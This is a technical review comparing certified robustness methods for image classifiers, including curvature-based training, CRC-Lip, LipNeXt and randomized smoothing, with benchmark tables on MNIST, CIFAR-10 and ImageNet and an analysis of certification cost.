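1. It chooses the rival class and computes the curvature bounds for that margin.
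2. It looks for the lowest margin within distance ρ of x₀ by solving the dual attack problem, which adds η/2 times the squared distance from x₀ to the margin.
3. It computes the cross-entropy loss at the point it finds, adds γK, and updates the weights.

In the second step, the program moves from its current point x to

(Kx − ∇f(x) + ηx₀)/(K + η).

This formula combines a step down the margin's gradient with a pull back towards the original image. It comes from replacing the margin with a parabola of curvature K that touches the margin at x and lies above it everywhere else, then moving to the minimum of the resulting expression. This move can't increase the true expression, which equals its replacement at x and never exceeds it. The search can take 600 gradient calculations per image, as can a certificate.

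The attack works well only if K is small. The multiplier η must be at least K to make the problem convex, and the solution lies at a distance from x₀ equal to the slope there divided by η. With K = 343,582, the solution is almost identical to the original image, and CRT becomes ordinary training. Consistent with this, a four-layer sigmoid network trained with CRT but without the penalty kept 83.04% accuracy under a PGD attack at radius 0.5, about the same as the 83.27% for standard training.

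With the penalty, the program can often prove that it has found the worst point in the ball. At radius 0.5 and without the penalty, it did so for 5.05% of test images with two layers and for none with three or four. With the penalty, it did so for every test image, using γ = 0.03 for two layers, 0.05 for three and 0.07 for four. The paper labels all these networks as sigmoid, but the accuracies for the regularised four-layer networks match those of a tanh network in another table, so their label may be wrong.

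### The 2020 comparison

Singla and Feizi compared CRT with two earlier methods of certified training. CROWN-IBP uses interval-bound propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron as the input varies within the ball. COAP uses a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of possible outputs with a larger convex set that is easier to search. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1.58 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

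| Data set | Layers | CRT, softplus | CROWN-IBP, softplus | CROWN-IBP, ReLU | COAP, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 69.79% | 42.36% | 44.96% | 44.29% |
| MNIST | 3 | 57.78% | 42.14% | 44.74% | 44.21% |
| MNIST | 4 | 53.19% | 41.34% | 43.83% | 44.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 54.39% | 47.19% | 48.61% | 46.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 53.4% | 46.52% | 48.69% | 46.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 49.6% | 46.21% | 48.08% | 45.1% |

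CRT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, and its ordinary accuracy is higher too. On MNIST with two layers, its ordinary accuracy is 98.68%, compared with 89.49% for the better of the two other methods.

The difference in activations doesn't explain the result. CROWN-IBP also works with softplus, but its certified accuracy was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower than with ReLU. Comparing CRT with the ReLU versions of competing methods therefore favours those methods.

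Other features of the comparison favour CRT. Its certificates cover only the runner-up class, while the figures for the other methods may cover all nine incorrect classes. The other methods also suit a different kind of attack, in which each pixel can change by a limited amount. Interval bounds record a separate range for each of the 1,024 neurons in a layer, so they allow for every neuron reaching its extreme at once, which a change of limited l2 length usually can't cause. Methods designed for l2 distances would have made a stronger comparison. Singla and Feizi cite earlier work on 1-Lipschitz networks but don't test one.

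The results also depend on tuning. The paper uses a different γ for each depth and picks the CROWN-IBP setting with the best certified accuracy. With γ at 0.05 instead of 0.07, the four-layer MNIST network would have had a certified accuracy of 44.44%, slightly below COAP.

CRT's lead over the better rival also shrinks with depth, from 24.8 points to 13.0 and then 8.5 on MNIST, and from 5.8 points to 4.7 and then 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The lead is smaller at radius 0.5, ranging from 2.9 to 4.1 points on MNIST and from 0.6 to 3.8 on Fashion-MNIST. All the networks are fully connected and have at most four layers. The comparison is good evidence that curvature training beats these two methods on small, shallow networks at a large l2 radius, but weak evidence about deeper ones.

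Randomized smoothing's results were closer to CRT's. On sigmoid networks at radius 0.5, CRT had a certified accuracy of 95.61% with two layers, compared with 93.75% for the best smoothing result. The figures were 94.99% and 94.00% with three layers, and 93.41% and 93.68% with four. On four-layer tanh networks, smoothing was 2.2 percentage points higher. Unlike CRT's figures, the smoothing figures have a small risk of error.

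### Certified gains and empirical gains

Adversarial training usually makes a network hard to attack without making it easy to certify. Singla and Feizi also tested PGD training and TRADES, two common forms of adversarial training that don't limit the curvature bound. The table shows the results for four-layer sigmoid networks on MNIST at radius 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
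|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.39% | 83.27% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 98.84% | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| TRADES | 98.76% | 96.67% | 0.00% |
| Penalty only | 97.41% | 91.71% | 89.61% |
| CRT | 97.83% | 94.65% | 93.41% |

TRADES has the highest accuracy under attack, two percentage points above CRT, but the curvature method gives no guarantee for the TRADES network at this radius. For the CRT network, it guarantees that no attack aimed at the runner-up class can bring accuracy below 93.41%.

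Several methods that reduce curvature are supported only by the first kind of evidence. Some penalise only an estimate of the curvature at the training images, while others limit curvature through the network's design. According to Entesari and colleagues, Srinivas and colleagues (2022) used centred softplus activations and a version of batch normalisation with a limited Lipschitz constant. Centred softplus is softplus shifted to pass through the origin. As its sharpness b falls towards zero, it approaches the straight line x/2, so a lower b means less curvature. Batch normalisation divides a layer's values by their measured spread, which can greatly magnify small differences unless its Lipschitz constant is limited.

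Entesari and colleagues describe the resulting gain in robustness as empirical. Certifying that gain would require a valid upper bound on K for the whole network and a radius for each test image. The bound would also have to be small, and limiting each layer separately doesn't ensure that.

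## Measured comparisons on image benchmarks

The main direct test of curvature training against Lipschitz training is a 2024 experiment on CIFAR-10. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network, an eight-layer convolutional network, and a small 1-Lipschitz network with SLL layers. For the first two, they compared curvature training with CRM, a Lipschitz-based method from the 2023 paper that introduced LipLT. CRM trains a network to have large Lipschitz radii. All figures in the table are percentages of the test set.

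| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | Standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected, 4 million parameters | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
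| Convolutional, 0.7 million | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 1-Lipschitz, 1 million | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| 1-Lipschitz, 1 million | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

On the fully connected network, the curvature method's certified accuracy is 9.4 percentage points higher than CRM's at radius 36/255 and about 16 points higher at the two larger radii. Ordinary accuracy is slightly higher than with standard training. On the convolutional network, the lead over CRM is similar, but ordinary accuracy is almost 19 points lower than with standard training.

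The convolutional network also has lower certified accuracy than the fully connected one, although convolutions normally suit images better. Depth is a likely reason, since the curvature bound grows with each layer and the convolutional network has eight layers, while the fully connected one has six.

The program adjusts the weight of the curvature penalty after every batch. It raises the weight while the average training accuracy is above 60% and lowers it otherwise, which probably explains why both penalised networks end up near 60% on the test set. (The printed update rule takes a minimum where it needs a maximum. As printed, the weight could never exceed 0.01, the value meant to be its lower limit.)

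The results seem to depend a good deal on such settings. The six-layer network that Entesari and colleagues used for their attack certificates has the same design as the fully connected one here, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 47.16%, about five points lower. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is more than half the lead over CRM.

### The penalty on a 1-Lipschitz network

Adding the curvature penalty to the SLL network raises certified accuracy by 1.6, 4.3 and 5.1 points at the three radii and lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points. An SLL layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any weights, but its curvature depends on them. With one input and one neuron of weight θ, the layer's second derivative is −2θσ″(θx + b), so shrinking θ lowers the curvature without changing the Lipschitz bound.

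The gain at 36/255 is small, and a few more training runs could change it. The gain at 108/255 is more convincing, but Lipschitz methods can also trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected, the 1-Lipschitz network AOL has 71.6% ordinary accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255, while CPL, also 1-Lipschitz, has 78.5% and 33.0%. Brau and colleagues attribute higher certified accuracy at large radii partly to a temperature setting in the training loss, which AOL's developers introduced. Entesari and colleagues don't report an SLL network tuned for larger radii, so the table can't show whether the curvature penalty works better than such tuning.

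The SLL network is also very small. Hu and colleagues report 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% at the same three radii for a larger version with 236 million parameters, far above anything in the 2024 table.

### Training and certification change together

The table reports only one type of certificate, Lipschitz or curvature, for each trained network. The CRM rows and the plain SLL row use Lipschitz-based training and Lipschitz certificates, while the rows with a curvature penalty use curvature-based training and curvature certificates. Separating the effect of the training method from the effect of the certificate would require also measuring the Lipschitz certified accuracy of the curvature-trained network and the curvature certified accuracy of the CRM network.

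On a curvature-trained network of the six-layer design, the curvature radius was larger than the Lipschitz radius for every test image, so the certificate contributes something to the gain, or at least doesn't reduce it. But Entesari and colleagues show this only with histograms of the radii and don't report the certified accuracy of the Lipschitz certificate, so the size of the contribution is unknown.

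The Lipschitz result for the penalised SLL network is missing, although it would have taken almost no computation, since the radius is the margin divided by √2. If the Lipschitz radii also grew under the penalty, much of the improvement would come from training.

The networks may also differ in their activation functions, which the paper doesn't name. The curvature-trained networks must use smooth ones, but the CRM networks may have used ReLU.

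### A smooth head on a 1-Lipschitz network

One network can also combine the two kinds of certificate. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* introduced CRC-Lip, which uses a Lipschitz bound for most of the network and curvature only for the end. A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network turns an image into 1,024 features, and a head turns those features into logits. The head is a fully connected network with one hidden softplus layer, which replaces the usual single linear layer.

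The head has no Lipschitz constraint, so the network as a whole is no longer 1-Lipschitz. A certificate for the head is nevertheless valid for the image. Write φ(x) for the features of image x, and suppose the curvature method certifies a radius R for the head at φ(x). If an image x′ changes the decision, its features are at least R away from φ(x), and the two images are at least as far apart as their features because φ is 1-Lipschitz:

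‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≥ R.

If φ has Lipschitz constant L instead of 1, the same argument gives a radius of R/L. The program uses this correction because the layers in the first part are only approximately orthogonal. At test time it computes 15 terms of each layer's exponential series, multiplies the layers' estimated Lipschitz constants and divides every radius by the product.

The proof doesn't require differentiating φ, so only the head has to be smooth. φ can keep its MaxMin activations, whose kinks would rule out a finite K for the whole network. Confining curvature to a single hidden layer also avoids the main weakness of curvature bounds, which is that they loosen quickly with depth.

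Training has to keep the head's curvature low. For each image, the program looks for the worst feature vector within 36/255 of φ(x) and trains on that vector, with a penalty on the head's curvature bound. To update the earlier layers, it uses the gradient at the worst vector as if it were the gradient at φ(x). The paper calls this a practical shortcut and suggests that a more principled treatment might do better.

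The certificate comes from the convex problem that Singla and Feizi introduced in 2020. The program sets the radius to zero unless the solver's final gradient has norm at most 0.000001, in case the solver stopped too early. If the program reports the distance to the minimiser, as the 2020 method does, some inputs could have larger certificates than the published ones.

### Gains at different depths

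The baseline is the same type of convolutional network with max pooling, a linear last layer and last-layer normalisation. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 63.31% to 67.13% at 36/255, from 46.42% to 53.17% at 72/255, and from 31.53% to 38.60% at 108/255.

The two figures at 36/255 come from networks of different depths, with 21 convolutional layers in the best baseline and 6 in the best CRC-Lip network. The new networks also use a different pooling layer, projection pooling. Pooling shrinks the representation by merging values, usually by keeping the larger of two. Projection pooling instead treats the two values as a point in the plane and returns its signed distance to a V-shaped line whose angle the network learns. This is 1-Lipschitz because moving a point can't change its distance to a fixed line by more than the length of the move.

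An appendix gives results with the new pooling layer alone, so readers can work out what the head adds. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 for five of the eight depths.

| Convolutional layers | Baseline | New pooling | New pooling and head | Gain from the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.09% | 62.17% | 67.13% | 4.96 points |
| 11 | 62.82% | 62.02% | 66.75% | 4.73 |
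| 21 | 63.31% | 63.25% | 66.45% | 3.20 |
| 31 | 59.65% | 59.17% | 66.05% | 6.88 |
| 41 | 55.74% | 54.22% | 65.51% | 11.29 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the head. Across all eight depths, the new pooling layer changes certified accuracy by −2.3 to +2.1 points and lowers it more often than it raises it. The paper has no error bars, because repeated training would have taken too much computation, so differences of this size may be noise. The final networks also use a faster, approximate gradient for the orthogonal layers, which on its own changes certified accuracy by −1.3 to +0.4 points.

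The total gain is largest in the deepest network, at 9.8 points, mostly because the baseline gets worse. From 21 to 41 layers, the baseline's certified accuracy falls by 7.6 points, while the accuracy with the new head falls by only 0.9. The new head reduces the harm from added depth, but the six-layer network is still the best. The paper doesn't explain why the linear layer does so badly on deep networks.

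The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100. The best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 34.52% to 39.27%, and the gain from the head grew from 2.5 points with 6 layers to 11.6 points with 41 layers. But these certificates cover only the ten classes with the largest logits.

Like the 2024 experiment, this one changes both training and certification. The new head has a hidden layer, adversarial training in feature space, a curvature penalty and a curvature certificate, while the linear layer has none of these. LipLT could bound the Lipschitz constant of such a small head with little computation, but the paper doesn't report a Lipschitz certificate for it. The ablation therefore shows that the new head helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from the curvature certificate.

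### LipNeXt

Lipschitz certification has since scaled to far larger networks. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, is a 1-Lipschitz architecture with up to 2 billion parameters. It contains no convolutions, because keeping them orthogonal takes a lot of computation.

Each LipNeXt block first adds a learned value to every image position, so that later steps can depend on position. It then multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, moves some of the resulting channels one step left, right, up or down, and multiplies by the transpose of R. Moving the channels mixes information between neighbouring positions. Finally, the block applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation. After the last block, a pooling layer replaces each channel with the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions.

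Hu and colleagues prove that if an image wraps around at its edges, a convolution filter that acts on one channel and preserves all distances can have only one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only move values around and possibly flip their signs. For example, a filter with two entries that adds a times each value to b times the next one multiplies a constant signal by a + b and an alternating signal by a − b. Both signals keep their length only if (a + b)² and (a − b)² are both 1. Subtracting one from the other gives 4ab = 0, so a or b must be zero.

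The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. When it acts on half the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation, and like MaxMin it preserves the gradient's length.

The two square matrices in each block contain almost all the parameters. With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, they contain 2 × 32 × 4,096², or about 1.07 billion.

The next table compares LipNeXt with the curvature results and two other Lipschitz methods on CIFAR-10. BRONet is a 2025 convolutional network with orthogonal layers. None of the networks in the table used extra training images.

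| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| CRC-Lip, 6 convolutional layers | not stated | 79.4% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| SLL, largest version | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 1,024 channels | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
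| LipNeXt, 2,048 channels | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The 2022 CRC-Lip network beats the much larger SLL network at a radius of 36/255 but trails it at the other two radii. Both LipNeXt networks beat CRC-Lip at all three. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only earlier method that beats LipNeXt on any CIFAR-10 measure, at 108/255, but their table shows that SLL also beats LipNeXt at that radius.

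Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 but lowers it at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, since CIFAR-10 has few images for networks of this size.

### ImageNet and the limits of scale

On ImageNet, the hardest of these benchmarks, LipNeXt's lead over earlier Lipschitz methods depends on the radius. LiResNet, the network in the first row of the table, controls its Lipschitz constant with a penalty during training.

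| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

With extra images, BRONet certifies slightly more of the test set than the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt and half a percentage point less than the larger LipNeXt. The difference is clearer at radius 1, where the larger LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, the only earlier network for which Hu and colleagues give a figure at that radius.

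The figures for the two radii come from separately trained LipNeXt networks, so they are not points on a single curve. The network trained for radius 1 has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, 16 percentage points lower than the network trained for radius 36/255.

In experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, width appeared to matter more than depth. With 32 blocks, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 64 blocks raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and doubling the depth to 128 blocks brought no further gain.

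LipNeXt still trails randomized smoothing on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to reach 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with a small risk of error in the certificates. LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy even at radius 36/255, which is less than a third as large.

The published curvature experiments are much smaller than LipNeXt's. Entesari and colleagues' largest network has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as the largest LipNeXt, and neither their paper nor the one on CRC-Lip goes beyond CIFAR-sized images. A curvature certificate with a global K is impossible for the whole of LipNeXt, because the absolute value has a kink at zero. A softplus head on LipNeXt would avoid this problem, since the CRC-Lip argument requires only that the layers before the head have a known Lipschitz constant, but Hu and colleagues don't try it.

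### Cost per certificate

A Lipschitz certificate takes a single evaluation, which Brau and colleagues describe as the least computation currently known for such a guarantee. The table compares the computation needed to certify one CIFAR-10 image against all nine other classes.

| Certificate | Work per image |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz radius | One evaluation of the network |
| Closed curvature formula with a global K | One evaluation and nine gradients |
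| CRC-Lip | One evaluation of the first part, then nine convex problems in the head |
| Randomized smoothing, as in 2019 | About 100,000 evaluations |

A gradient takes roughly as much computation as an evaluation, so the closed curvature formula takes about ten times as much computation as the Lipschitz radius on the same network. ImageNet has 999 rival classes, so the factor there would be about a thousand unless a faster test ruled out most of them first.

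CRC-Lip needs many gradients for each convex problem, but only through the head, which has a single hidden layer. Neither the CRC-Lip paper nor the one by Entesari and colleagues gives the time per certificate, so these comparisons are based on operation counts.

The computation needed for one evaluation varies enormously between networks. With 15 terms in each exponential series, the 41-layer network in the CRC-Lip experiments performs roughly 600 convolutions per image, not counting the head. Brau and colleagues point out that a program can't avoid this by storing the finished layer, as it can for other orthogonal layers. The largest LipNeXt needs over 2 billion multiplications at each image position. The six-layer fully connected network needs about 40 million multiplications in total for an evaluation and nine gradients. A curvature certificate on a small network can therefore take much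 less computation than a Lipschitz certificate on a large one, although it will usually be weaker.

Training time doesn't depend only on the number of parameters either. On eight H100 processors, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with less than a tenth of the parameters. LipNeXt does its matrix multiplications in a fast 16-bit number format, whereas BRONet relies on Fourier transforms, whose complex numbers need more memory and computation.

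### Extra data and other differences between papers

Extra training images can raise certified accuracy more than a change in network design. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without additional images generated by a diffusion model. The extra images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 108/255. BRONet's certified accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.3% at radius 36/255. Without extra images, the smaller LipNeXt, which is about the same size as BRONet, leads it by only 0.6 percentage points at that radius.

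The highest CIFAR-10 figure in the LipNeXt paper, 81.7% at 36/255, comes from a network with 512 million parameters that was trained with the extra images. We would learn very little about curvature by comparing it with the curvature-trained network's 52.09%, because the LipNeXt network has more than a hundred times as many parameters and far more training data.

Training settings also differ. Entesari and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 in the CRC-Lip experiments, and they list no data augmentation (such as random crops and flips of the training images). LipNeXt uses the training recipe and loss function of earlier large Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues decline to rank even the Lipschitz methods by performance, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the target radius.
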